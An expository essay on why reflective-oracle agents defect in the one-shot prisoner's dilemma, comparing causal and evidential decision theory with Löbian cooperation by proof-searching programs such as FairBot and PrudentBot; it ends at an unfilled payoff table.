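# Why reflective-oracle agents defect in the prisoner's dilemma

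## The prisoner's dilemma when each player can read the other's program

Two programs that read each other's source code and predict each other perfectly can still both defect in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, even though both would do better if both cooperated. Other programs in the same position cooperate.

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) proves that idealised decision makers play a Nash equilibrium when they have a reflective oracle, a device that lets programs predict other programs that use the same device. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means defecting. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies programs that can cooperate, such as FairBot, which cooperates if and only if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates with it. The two results do not contradict each other, because the programs work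 differently.

### The game and its payoffs

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the prisoner's dilemma at the RAND Corporation around 1950, and Albert Tucker added the story about prisoners. In the version that opens the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), a prosecutor holds two accomplices in separate cells and invites each to confess. If only one confesses, that prisoner goes free and the other serves a long sentence. They both get early parole if both confess, and token sentences if both stay silent. Staying silent is called cooperating, and confessing is called defecting.

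The payoffs below put the best outcome at 1 and the worst at 0. In each cell A's payoff comes first.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2/3, 2/3 | 0, 1 |
| **A defects** | 1, 0 | 1/3, 1/3 |

If B cooperates, A gets 1 by defecting and 2/3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1/3 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection strictly dominates cooperation, meaning it gives A a higher payoff whatever B does. The same is true for B.

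A best response is an action that maximises a player's expected payoff, given what the other players do. In this game, defecting is always A's best response, even if B randomises. If B cooperates with probability q, A's expected payoff is (2/3)q from cooperating and q + (1/3)(1 − q), or 1/3 + (2/3)q, from defecting. Defecting is therefore better by 1/3 for every value of q.

A rule such as "cooperate with probability q" is a mixed strategy, a probability distribution over actions. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, each of which is a best response to the others. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player's expected payoff falls as its probability of cooperating rises, whatever the other player does, so the only equilibrium is for both to defect with certainty. Each player then gets 1/3, although each would get 2/3 if both cooperated.

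Flood and Dresher seem to have regarded this as evidence against treating Nash equilibria as the natural solutions of games. They had two colleagues play the game a hundred times, and the pair did not defect in every round. John Nash, who commented on a draft, pointed out that behaviour over a hundred rounds does not show that defecting would be irrational in a game played once. Players who meet again can punish and reward each other. Everything that follows concerns players who cannot do this.

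### Playing against a copy

The argument from dominance depends on an unstated condition, that what the other player does is independent of one's own choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* opens with a student who overlooks a similar condition. She wrongly concludes that she should not study, because the effort would be wasted whether she is going to pass the exam or fail it. Studying changes her chance of passing, so she cannot hold the result fixed while she compares her options.

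However, there is more than one kind of independence, and the textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* traces the split between the two main theories of rational choice to this distinction. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent should choose the action with the highest expected utility conditional on choosing it, so it matters whether the agent's choice is *evidence* about the other player's. Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent should choose the action whose causal consequences have the highest expected utility, so only the choice's effects matter.

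The theories usually agree when the two players are strangers, but they disagree in the twin prisoner's dilemma, where each player faces an exact copy of itself. The copies are in separate rooms, cannot communicate, and know that they reason alike.

An evidential reasoner conditions on each action in turn. If she cooperates, her copy has cooperated too, and she gets 2/3. If she defects, her copy has also defected, and she gets 1/3, so she cooperates. A causal reasoner starts from some probability q that her copy cooperates. Her action cannot affect her copy's, so q is the same for both of her options. By the payoff table, defecting then gives her 1/3 more than cooperating, so she defects, and her copy does too.

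The theories can disagree even when the likeness is imperfect. Let p be the player's probability that her opponent will make the same choice she does. For an evidential reasoner, cooperating is worth (2/3)p and defecting is worth (1/3)p + (1 − p), so she cooperates whenever p is above 3/4. A causal reasoner defects whatever p is, as long as the match comes from similarity and not from influence.

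Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, connected this game to Newcomb's problem, which philosophers were already debating. In that problem, a player may take or leave a visible thousand dollars, and a closed box holds a million if a reliable predictor foresaw that she would leave the thousand. Lewis observed that a good way to predict someone is to put a replica of her in a replica of her predicament and watch. A fellow prisoner is such a replica, though usually a poor one, so each prisoner faces a Newcomb problem in which the other's choice serves as the prediction. Lewis also worked out that the two theories diverge only when the replica's reliability exceeds (1 + r)/2, where r is the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million. In the payoff table above, defecting always adds 1/3 to one's own payoff and the other player's cooperation always adds 2/3,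 so r is 1/2 and Lewis's formula gives the same threshold of 3/4.

Lewis thought it rational to defect "no matter how much alike the two partners may be", even if they are certain to decide alike. The player's choice does not affect what her partner does, and either way she ends up better off than if she had cooperated. A thought experiment in *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* makes this argument hard to dismiss. It concerns Newcomb's problem but applies directly here. In the prisoner's dilemma version, a friend has seen what the copy chose and has promised to signal which action would be better for the player. The friend signals "defect" whether the copy cooperated or defected. The player therefore knows the advice in advance, and it seems odd to ignore it merely because no such friend exists.

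The obvious objection is that copies who follow this advice get 1/3 each, while copies who ignore it get 2/3 each. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) raise this objection in *Functional Decision Theory*, using a version where two cooperating twins receive a million dollars each and two defecting twins receive a thousand each. They find it strange that the correct theory of rationality would be one we wouldn't want people we love to follow, because its followers do worse.

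Causal theorists reply that a defector whose copy defects could only have received 1/3 or 0, and she took the larger. A cooperator whose copy cooperates could have had 1 but took 2/3. On this account, cooperators do better because they were luckier in their opponents, and a situation that rewards people for being disposed to cooperate rewards irrationality. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that a problem can be unfair in this way if it punishes an agent for using a particular decision procedure. But they deny that Newcomb's predictor does this, since she responds only to what the player will do, not to how the player decides. The same is true of the twins' dilemma, where the payoffs depend only on the two actions.

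The two sides agree about the payoffs but disagree about the agent's counterfactual model, meaning its account of what would happen if it took each available action, including those it does not take. When a causal reasoner imagines changing her action, she holds her copy's action fixed, so she imagines two identical reasoners reaching different conclusions. Yudkowsky and Soares think this ignores the most important fact about the situation, which is that the two reason identically. In their own theory, the agent imagines that the shared decision procedure has a different output, so both actions change together. But the procedure can logically have only one output, so the agent must reason about what would follow if it had another, and they concede that there is no satisfactory account of how to do this. They also point out that any deterministic agent, including a causal reasoner, has to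 imagine taking actions that it will certainly not take. This suggests that neither side can settle the dispute by accusing the other of imagining the impossible.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on causal decision theory describes a partial compromise. A causal theorist can agree that it is rational, before the predictor makes its prediction, to cultivate the disposition to leave the thousand behind, but still insist that the act itself is irrational when the time comes. Yudkowsky and Soares object that a theory is a poor candidate for the correct one if its followers would, given the chance, stop using it in future problems. Philosophers have argued about Newcomb's problem for more than fifty years and show no sign of agreeing.

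Some writers have extended the twin's reasoning to any two rational players. Anatol Rapoport argued in the 1960s that players who know each other to be rational should be able to cooperate, and Douglas Hofstadter later named the idea superrationality. On this view, two rational players in the same situation will reason alike and so must make the same choice, and each should prefer that it be cooperation. Binmore (1987), in *Modeling Rational Players*, rejected this argument and considered cooperation irrational in this game. As Barasz and colleagues quote him, a rational player must be able to cope with opponents who reason differently from herself, and to exploit them if they play badly. That requirement is reasonable whether or not one shares his view of cooperation, and it means that a program facing an unfamiliar program has to find out what that program will do.

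### Why programs cannot simply run each other

Suppose players A and B are programs, and each has the other's source code. Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result about computation, guarantees that two programs can each have access to the other's full text, even though each may have to refer to itself. The natural way for A to predict B is to run B. If B also predicts A by running it, then A runs B, which runs A, which runs B, and neither ever chooses an action.

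Even if a cleverer method than simulation avoids the loop, there may be no correct mutual prediction, or several. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the prisoner's dilemma describes one player who adopts the rule "do the same as the other" while the other adopts "do the opposite". No pair of actions satisfies both rules. If both players instead adopt "do the same as the other", mutual cooperation and mutual defection both satisfy the rules, and the rules don't determine which one occurs.

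Fallenstein and colleagues show that ordinary self-interest leads to the same problem as these seemingly perverse rules. Their example is Matching Pennies, a game in which two players each choose heads or tails. The first player wins a dollar if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs with unlimited computing power, and each predicts the other correctly. If the first program plays heads, the second foresees this and plays tails. The first foresees that and plays tails too, which contradicts the assumption that it plays heads. Starting from tails leads to the same contradiction, so the two programs cannot both predict each other correctly and both act on their predictions.

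Binmore imagined a game in which the players are Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer program, and exchange complete descriptions of themselves before play begins. A perfectly rational machine ought to be able to predict its opponents, since it knows every detail of their design, and a universal Turing machine can work out what another machine does by imitating it. But Binmore argued, in a passage that Fallenstein and colleagues quote, that it cannot predict its opponents "perfectly and simultaneously participate in the action of the game". He concluded that perfect rationality is, in this sense, an unattainable ideal.

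Giving both players a halting oracle does not in general let them predict each other. A halting oracle is a hypothetical device, more powerful than any real machine, that reports whether any given ordinary program will eventually stop or run for ever. A player with one can predict any ordinary program by checking whether it stops and, if it does, running it to the end. But an opponent that also has a halting oracle is not an ordinary program, so the device does not in general cover it. A stronger oracle of the same kind would not help in Matching Pennies either, because the contradiction there follows whenever both players are deterministic and both predict correctly.

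Classical game theory avoids this problem by giving up determinism. In the only Nash equilibrium of Matching Pennies, each player chooses heads with probability 1/2. Neither can gain by changing strategy, because heads and tails win equally often against a fair coin, and each can know the other's probabilities exactly without contradiction. There is some dispute over what these probabilities mean. *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2015) describes two readings, in which players either delegate the choice to a randomising device or choose in some ordinary way that leaves their opponents uncertain. Fallenstein and colleagues objected instead that a game theorist must begin with an explicit list of the players and treat them as special objects, whereas in the physical world a player is part of the environment, like a rock or a cloud. They wanted agents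 that could find and predict their opponents within the environment.

The payoffs give no reason to expect that agents that can predict each other will cooperate. Matching Pennies is hard for a program that cannot predict its opponent, because the best response depends on what the opponent does. In the prisoner's dilemma, a causal reasoner can defect without predicting anything, and would still defect with a perfect prediction. Suppose two programs, playing different opponents, each correctly predict that their opponent will cooperate. If the first chooses the best response, it defects and gets 1, while the second, if built to return cooperation for cooperation, gets 2/3. How a program predicts its opponent is therefore a separate question from how it chooses given that prediction, and the reflective-oracle agent and FairBot differ on both.

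## The reflective-oracle agent and why it defects

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano's agents make each decision with a single query to a reflective oracle. In the prisoner's dilemma, the oracle must answer "defect" because of the agent's counterfactual model. With a different counterfactual model and the same oracle, two copies of an agent cooperate.

### What the oracle answers

The programs in this setting have two abilities that ordinary programs lack. They can flip a coin with any rational bias, and they can consult an oracle, O. A query consists of a machine M, which must halt with probability 1 and output either 0 or 1, and a rational number p between 0 and 1. The oracle replies with 0 or 1. It is reflective if its replies meet two conditions for every query:

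- If M outputs 1 with probability greater than p, then O(M, p) = 1 with certainty.
- If M outputs 1 with probability less than p, then O(M, p) = 0 with certainty.

M may consult O, so its behaviour can depend on the oracle's answers, including answers about M. If M outputs 1 with probability exactly p, neither condition applies, and the oracle may randomise its answer with any probability. Answers to separate calls are independent, even when the queries are identical.

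Because the oracle can randomise, a liar program doesn't produce a contradiction. Such a program queries the oracle on whether it outputs 1 more than half the time, then outputs the opposite of the answer: M() = 1 − O(M, 1/2). Let x be the probability that the oracle answers 1, so that M outputs 1 with probability 1 − x. If 1 − x were above 1/2, the first condition would require x = 1, and M would never output 1. If 1 − x were below 1/2, the second condition would require x = 0, and M would always output 1. That leaves x = 1/2, so M outputs 1 half the time. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, point out that every reflective oracle must answer this query with 1 half the time.

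Other queries allow more than one value of x. If a program repeats the oracle's answer instead of reversing it, so that M() = O(M, 1/2), x can be 0, 1/2 or 1. Reflective oracles can therefore differ from one another, which matters in games with several equilibria.

Fallenstein and colleagues prove that a reflective oracle exists (Theorem 2.1), using an infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. The proof considers guesses about how often the oracle answers 1 to each query and how often each machine outputs 1. Each guess has a set of acceptable corrections, in which the oracle's answers must fit the guessed outputs and the machines' outputs must follow from the guess by one step of computation. Kakutani's theorem gives conditions under which some guess is one of its own corrections. Such a guess is a fixed point, an assignment of behaviour to all programs that stays true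 when each program acts on a correct prediction of the others.

Kakutani's theorem requires that any average of two acceptable corrections also be acceptable. An oracle that could not randomize between 0 and 1 would fail this condition when M's probability is exactly p, because both answers would be acceptable but no mixture of them would be. In *Topological truth predicates*, a blog post about an earlier version of the idea, Fallenstein (2014) noted that the usual proof that Nash equilibria exist relies on the same kind of theorem.

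The proof does not show how to construct the oracle. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) later showed that no reflective oracle is computable, but that at least one is limit-computable. An ordinary program can therefore produce guesses that converge on that oracle's behaviour, although nobody can tell at any given point how close the guesses are. Researchers still use reflective oracles, and not only for games. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) uses them to study an ideal predictor of binary sequences.

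### How the agent decides

Fallenstein and colleagues represent the world as a program W() that returns an outcome. If the agent is unsure what the world is like, W() first draws a hypothesis at random according to the agent's beliefs. The agent's own program, A(), is part of this world. The agent also has a counterfactual model W(a), which returns the outcome that would follow if the agent took action a. The model must satisfy W() = W(A()), so it must return the actual outcome for the action the agent actually takes.

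The agent has two actions, 0 and 1, and a utility function u with values between 0 and 1. It should choose the action a that gives the higher expected value of u(W(a)). It cannot find that value by running W(a) many times and averaging the results, because the world may contain other agents doing the same, and the programs would again run each other in an endless loop.

A program with a reflective oracle can estimate the two values without running anything. It can determine a machine's output probability to any desired precision by querying the oracle about that machine at different thresholds. But Wyeth and colleagues note that computing each action's value precisely enough and choosing the action with the larger value does not handle ties. Ties are common in game theory because a player who randomises in equilibrium must be indifferent between the actions it might take.

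The agent avoids this difficulty by asking about the comparison directly. Let E be a machine that returns 1 with probability

(u(W(1)) − u(W(0)) + 1) / 2

and returns 0 otherwise. The difference between the two utilities lies between −1 and 1, so adding 1 and halving the result gives a probability. On average over whatever is random in W, E returns 1 more than half the time exactly when action 1 has the higher expected utility. The agent's whole program is then a single query, A() = O(E, 1/2). If the actions tie, the oracle may answer at random, which does no harm because either action is optimal.

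By Theorem 3.1, the oracle is reflective on this query if and only if the agent's action maximises expected utility. In the paper's example, the world pays $20 for action 0 and $15 for action 1. If those outcomes have utilities of 1 and 3/4, E returns 1 with probability 3/8, so the oracle must answer 0 and the agent collects $20.

The agent passes E's description to the oracle instead of running E, and it halts after one call, so another agent's model of the world can safely contain it. An agent with more than two actions can compare the first two, then compare the better one with the third, and so on.

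### How the agents reach a Nash equilibrium

Suppose two such agents, A and B, are in the same world, and let F(a, b) be the outcome when A takes action a and B takes action b. The real outcome is F(A(), B()). A's counterfactual model is W(a) = F(a, B()), which replaces A's action with a and keeps B's actual action. Similarly, B's model is F(A(), b).

Theorem 4.1 states that the two agents' probabilities of choosing action 1 form a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle is reflective on both agents' queries. This follows from Theorem 3.1. Each agent maximises expected utility given what the other actually does, so each plays a best response. The theorem holds for any number of players.

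In Matching Pennies, let action 1 be tails, and suppose the second player chooses tails with probability q. The first player, who wants to match, wins with probability q by playing tails and 1 − q by playing heads. The formula for E then gives a probability of q, so the first player in effect asks the oracle whether the second plays tails more than half the time. By the same calculation, the second asks whether the first plays *heads* more than half the time. Together the two queries form a version of the liar program, and the only consistent solution is for both players to choose tails with probability 1/2. The agents' programs contain no coin flips, so the randomness comes from the oracle's answers.

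If both players win by matching, there are three solutions: both play heads, both play tails, or both choose at random with equal odds. Which one occurs depends on the oracle. Theorem 4.1 also has a converse: for every Nash equilibrium of a game, some reflective oracle makes the agents play it. We can find such an oracle by fixing its answers to the players' queries at the equilibrium probabilities. A second part of Theorem 2.1 then guarantees that its other answers can be chosen to make it reflective. Fallenstein described the choice of equilibrium as "outsourced to the oracle" in a comment under the 2014 post.

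### The prisoner's dilemma

Let action 1 be defection and action 0 be cooperation. With the payoffs used earlier, A gains 1/3 by defecting, however likely B is to cooperate. E therefore returns 1 with probability (1/3 + 1)/2, or 2/3. This is above 1/2, so the oracle must answer 1, and A defects. By the same calculation, B defects too.

Unlike in the matching game, every reflective oracle gives the same answer here, because the calculation no longer depends on B's behaviour. More generally, whenever one action strictly dominates the other, E's probability falls on the same side of 1/2 whatever the other players do.

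The agent defects even against an opponent that would cooperate if it did. Suppose B is a different program, B() = O(A, 1/2), which takes whichever action A is more likely to take. A program that always cooperated would get 2/3 against B. But in the agent's model, F(a, B()), B's action is the same for both values of a. The agent again finds a gain of 1/3 from defecting, so it defects. B defects too, and each gets 1/3.

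Fallenstein and colleagues discuss Matching Pennies in their paper but not the prisoner's dilemma, where mutual defection is a corollary of Theorem 4.1. In the comments on the 2014 post, a reader asked whether the framework would lead to this outcome in the symmetric prisoner's dilemma. Fallenstein replied that it would, since the agents play Nash equilibria, but did not advocate this as "a desirable feature". The post had already mentioned that there are many reasons to doubt that Nash equilibria are a good model of real players, including superintelligent AI systems.

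### The counterfactual model makes the difference

Defection depends on the step W(a) = F(a, B()), which specifies how the agent's counterfactual model treats the other agent. Theorem 3.1 does not lead to defection by itself, because it establishes only that the agent picks the best action according to that model. Poor prediction is not the cause either, since the oracle's answers about both agents are correct.

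Fallenstein and colleagues take this step because they are modelling causal decision theory. They imagine a robot that evaluates an action by simulating what would happen if someone replaced the output signal of its decision-making component. Replacing one robot's signal does not change the signal of a second robot in another room, even if the two are identical.

Suppose that B is an exact copy of A, and that A's model accounts for this by putting a in both places, so that W(a) = F(a, a). The 2015 paper does not include this variant, but the paper's definitions are enough to work out what happens. The table compares the two models. In the first column, B's actual action is to defect.

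| | Opponent held fixed: F(a, B()) | Copy changes too: F(a, a) |
|---|---|---|
| Utility of defecting, u(W(1)) | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Utility of cooperating, u(W(0)) | 0 | 2/3 |
| Probability that E returns 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Oracle's answer | 1 (defect) | 0 (cooperate) |

The same oracle, given the same type of query, now has to answer "cooperate". Both copies receive that answer, and each gets 2/3.

The new model must also satisfy the paper's condition that W() = W(A()). Since E returns 1 with probability 1/3 rather than 1/2, the oracle cannot randomise, and the agent and its copy both cooperate with certainty. The real outcome is F(0, 0), which is what the model gives for action 0, so the condition holds.

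The original model also meets the condition, because its agent defects and the model correctly predicts mutual defection. The condition only tests a model on the action its agent takes, not on the alternative. The defecting agent's model implies that the agent would have got 0 by cooperating, while the cooperating agent's model implies that the agent would have got 1/3 by defecting. Nothing that happens in the game can show that either model is wrong. Causal theorists and Yudkowsky and Soares have the same disagreement over the twin prisoner's dilemma, which here concerns a function's value at one argument, the action not taken.

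However, F(a, a) cannot replace the original model in general, because it can fail the paper's condition when the agent randomises. Two copies that make the same query get independent answers. Suppose they play the game in which both win if their actions match. Under F(a, a), they win whichever action they take, so the actions tie and the oracle may answer each copy at random. If it does so with equal odds, the copies fail to match half the time, an outcome that F(a, a) rules out.

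Someone also has to tell the agent that B is a copy. The agent can learn from the oracle how B behaves, but similar behaviour does not establish that B's action would change with A's. The formula doesn't cover an opponent that is only roughly similar. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) instead describes agents that treat their own choices as evidence about what similar agents will do.

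### Self-ratification

Fallenstein and colleagues compare their reflection conditions to self-ratification, which James Joyce and Allan Gibbard used to justify mixed equilibria within causal decision theory. An action is self-ratifying if it still has the best causal consequences once the agent treats its choice of that action as evidence. In Matching Pennies against an accurate predictor, flipping a fair coin passes this test, but choosing heads or tails fails because either choice is evidence that the opponent has foreseen it.

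Richard Jeffrey introduced ratifiability to deal with cases like Newcomb's problem, where he thought his own evidential theory recommended the wrong act. Skyrms (1990) defines it precisely in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*. For each act, the agent updates the probabilities of the possible states of the world on the supposition that it chooses that act, then uses the same probabilities to calculate the expected utility of that act and of the alternatives. The act is ratifiable if no alternative has higher expected utility.

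In the twin prisoner's dilemma, only defection passes this test. If the player supposes that she will cooperate, she concludes that her copy will cooperate too. But defecting against a cooperating copy would get her 1 instead of 2/3, so cooperating is not ratifiable. If she supposes that she will defect, she concludes that her copy will defect too. Cooperating would then get her 0 instead of 1/3, so defecting is ratifiable. Skyrms similarly finds that taking both boxes is the only ratifiable act in Newcomb's problem.

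Learning about its copy from its own choice isn't enough to make an agent cooperate. The player in this test learns this way but still defects, because she holds the copy's action fixed when she compares her options.

### When the game is repeated

All of these results concern a game played once. In a repeated game, cooperating now can cause the other player to cooperate later, and a causal reasoner takes that into account.

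Wyeth and colleagues build an agent for repeated games with almost the same query as before, except that it compares the total value of present and future rewards after each action, with later rewards counting for less. Suppose the opponent cooperates until the agent defects, and then defects forever. Suppose also that each round counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before, and that values are scaled so that receiving 1 in every round is worth 1. With the payoffs used above, cooperating throughout is worth 2/3. Defecting brings 1 in the first round and 1/3 in each later round, which is worth 0.4. The machine in the agent's query then returns 1 with probability 11/30, so the oracle must answer "cooperate".

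The agent in this example knows its opponent's strategy. A player who doesn't can start with a probability distribution over possible strategies and learn from the opponent's moves. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that such players eventually play approximately a Nash equilibrium, provided that each begins by assigning positive probability to what the others actually do. This requirement, known as a grain of truth, is hard to meet because a player's best response is often more complicated than any strategy it has considered. Leike and colleagues give an example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma. If the players consider only strategies that cooperate until some fixed round or until the other defects, and then defect forever, the best response is always another strategy of that kind. This is no longer true if they also consider tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move.

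Reflective oracles let us define a much larger set of strategies. It includes all the computable ones, as well as the best responses of players who are uncertain which strategy in the set they face. Wyeth and colleagues use this set to meet Kalai and Lehrer's conditions. They prove that players who know the game they are repeating eventually play almost as they would in an approximate equilibrium, where no one could gain more than a small amount by switching strategy.

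If the players do not know the game, they may never converge to equilibrium. Leike and colleagues describe two players in repeated Matching Pennies whose initial beliefs make every departure from a fixed plan look disastrous, so neither ever experiments. The players do converge if they use Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and acts for a time as if it were true.

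The repeated prisoner's dilemma has both cooperative and non-cooperative equilibria, so convergence to an equilibrium does not guarantee cooperation. In the small example with fixed-round strategies, the players either cooperate forever or end up defecting forever, depending on their initial beliefs.

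## Agents that cooperate because they find a proof

A program can cooperate safely in a game played once if its action depends on its opponent's source code. The simplest such program cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. R. Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard described it in the 1980s, and Moshe Tennenholtz rediscovered it in 2004. Barasz and colleagues call it CliqueBot.

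Two CliqueBots cooperate and get 2/3 each. If one player submitted any other program, the other player's CliqueBot would defect, and the player who switched would get at most 1/3. Neither player can gain by switching, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which players choose programs that can read each other and the programs choose the actions. Tennenholtz named this a program equilibrium.

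*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) explains Tennenholtz's result that programs of this type can sustain any achievable payoffs that give each player at least what she could secure if the others tried to minimise her payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma that minimum is 1/3. An equilibrium could therefore have one player always cooperate while the other cooperates only 60% of the time, which gives them 0.4 and 0.8 respectively.

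CliqueBot is fragile, because an extra space in one player's code makes both programs defect. Caspar Oesterheld gave another example in a 2026 interview with Filan, *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*. One player writes "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect", and the other writes "if the programs are different, defect, otherwise cooperate". The rules mean the same thing, but the programs defect against each other, so the players have to agree on the exact text beforehand.

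### FairBot and Löb's theorem

FairBot cooperates if and only if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates with it. It ignores how the opponent's code is written. Its proofs use Peano Arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. PA can express statements about programs and proofs because both can be encoded as numbers.

Two FairBots cooperate with each other because of a result that Martin Löb published in 1955. One would expect them to defect, since each program's search for a proof seems to depend on the other's, so both searches should fail. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, reports putting a version of this problem to dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, all of whom gave either the wrong answer or an invalid argument for the right one.

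Write □P for the arithmetical sentence "P has a proof in PA", and PA ⊢ P for the fact that PA proves P. Löb's theorem is:

If PA ⊢ (□P → P), then PA ⊢ P.

In words, if PA can prove that P is true if it is provable, then PA can prove P. If PA is consistent, it can't prove □P → P for every P, even though we trust its proofs. When P is a contradiction, □P → P means that PA is consistent. By Löb's theorem, PA could prove this only if it could also prove the contradiction. Levine (2026) notes in *Math for AI safety* that this special case is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

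The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence S that is equivalent to "if S is provable, then P". Working inside PA, suppose that S is provable. Then "if S is provable, then P" is also provable, and so is "S is provable", because any proof of S can be checked in PA. Together these give a proof of P, and P is then true by the theorem's hypothesis. So PA proves that if S is provable, then P. This is equivalent to S, so PA proves S. PA therefore also proves that S is provable, and P follows.

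Vladimir Slepnev first proved, in an unpublished draft, that FairBot cooperates with itself. Barasz and colleagues give a version for two FairBots whose code may differ. Let A be the statement that the first cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first.

1. The second FairBot cooperates if A is provable, so PA ⊢ (□A → B). Similarly, PA ⊢ (□B → A).
2. Therefore, if A and B are both provable, both are true: PA ⊢ (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B).
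3. A proof of "A and B" yields a proof of each part: PA ⊢ □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B).
4. Combining these, PA ⊢ □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B).
5. By Löb's theorem, PA ⊢ A ∧ B.

Both searches therefore succeed, and both programs cooperate, which is called Löbian cooperation. The argument depends only on the rule each program follows, so the programs can be written in different programming languages. They can also use different axioms, provided both sets of axioms can prove everything in some shared system strong enough for the argument.

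FairBot cooperates with a copy of itself because it looks for a proof of cooperation. A reversed program would defect if it found a proof that its opponent defects, and otherwise cooperate. Two of these defect against each other, by the same argument with the actions swapped.

The outcome of the match between FairBot and the reversed program was an open problem until *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) solved it for a specific proof system and a limit on proof length. In that system, swapping the names of the two actions throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length. Since the reversed program is FairBot with the names swapped, the two must take opposite actions. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so it defects and gets 1, while the reversed program cooperates and gets 0.

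### PrudentBot

Barasz and colleagues call a program unexploitable if it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. FairBot is unexploitable as long as PA proves only true statements, because it cooperates only when it finds a proof in PA that its opponent cooperates with it.

However, FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, so it gets 2/3 when it could get 1 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues consider this a flaw. They imagine someone with a cold deciding whether to go out and infect other people. The virus could mutate into something worse but almost certainly won't. We could therefore describe it as an unconditional cooperator in a prisoner's dilemma, but nobody would infect their friends in return.

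Their improved program, PrudentBot, cooperates only if it finds two proofs:

- a proof in PA that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot
- a proof in PA+1 that the opponent defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects

PA+1 is PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent. CooperateBot fails the second test, so PrudentBot defects against it and gets a payoff of 1. FairBot and PrudentBot both pass, and PrudentBot cooperates with each of them by a Löbian argument like the one above.

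The second test needs the stronger system because FairBot defects against DefectBot only if PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove every statement, including that DefectBot cooperates, and PA cannot prove its own consistency. If PrudentBot used PA for both tests, it would no longer cooperate with itself.

Barasz and colleagues also show why PrudentBot has to consider a third program. They study modal agents, whose actions depend only on what is provable about how the opponent behaves towards them and towards simpler modal agents. A modal agent that considers only how its opponent treats *it*, and that provably cooperates with FairBot, also cooperates with CooperateBot. FairBot provably cooperates in return, so such an agent cannot distinguish it from CooperateBot.

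Oesterheld was not fully satisfied with this solution. He told Filan that the natural question is whether one's own defection would make the opponent defect, whereas PrudentBot checks how the opponent treats a different program. He also doubted that exploiting CooperateBot is always wise, since a player might choose at random between submitting CooperateBot and submitting a program that cooperates only with programs that cooperate with CooperateBot.

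### Choosing a program and choosing an action

Löbian cooperation is compatible with the result of Fallenstein and colleagues because FairBot follows a fixed rule about its opponent, whereas their agent compares the payoffs of its two actions. FairBot's code need not mention payoffs.

No program can get more than 2/3 against FairBot. A program that cooperates gets at most 2/3. A program that defects would get 1 if FairBot cooperated, but there is no proof that the program cooperates, so FairBot defects too and the program gets 1/3.

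FairBot gets 2/3 against itself, so it is a best response to itself, and a pair of FairBots is a program equilibrium. Their actions are not a Nash equilibrium of the original game, because a player facing a cooperator gains 1/3 by defecting. The results differ because a player who switches programs also changes what her opponent reads.

A causal reasoner who chooses which program to submit can submit FairBot, because her choice causally affects what the other program does. Suppose she is deciding between FairBot and DefectBot, and her opponent will submit FairBot, CooperateBot or DefectBot. FairBot earns her 1/3 more than DefectBot would against FairBot, 1/3 less against CooperateBot, and the same against DefectBot. She should submit FairBot if she thinks her opponent is more likely to submit FairBot than CooperateBot. If she is sure her opponent will submit DefectBot, she has no reason to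 prefer FairBot, and a pair of DefectBots is also a program equilibrium.

Critch considers an objection to FairBot's behaviour. Two FairBots run in separate rooms and print their answers at the same moment. Neither answer can affect the other, so it seems that either program could do better by printing "defect". Critch replies that no program can achieve this outcome. A program that would defect at the last moment is not FairBot, and its opponent would not have found a proof that it cooperates.

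Duclaux and colleagues consider the case where each player can always change what her program does without changing anything her opponent observes. They show that, if nobody randomises, the outcomes of program equilibria are then exactly the Nash equilibria of the original game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection. The oracle agent's counterfactual model likewise treats a change in the agent's own action as undetectable by the opponent.

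### FairBot against the oracle agent

The definitions are enough to work out what happens when an oracle agent plays FairBot, given two assumptions about FairBot. It searches only for proofs up to some fixed length, because the oracle agent's query must concern a machine that always halts. Its axioms include the two reflection conditions, because they must also cover oracles.

The oracle agent defects, as it does against any opponent, because its model holds FairBot's action fixed. FairBot looks for a proof that the oracle agent cooperates. That claim is false, so there is no proof, and FairBot defects. Each gets 1/3.

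The oracle agent's model implies that it would have got 0 by cooperating, yet CooperateBot gets 2/3 against the same FairBot.

The table gives the payoff to the program in each row, assuming that searches are long enough to find the proofs described above.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot | Oracle agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
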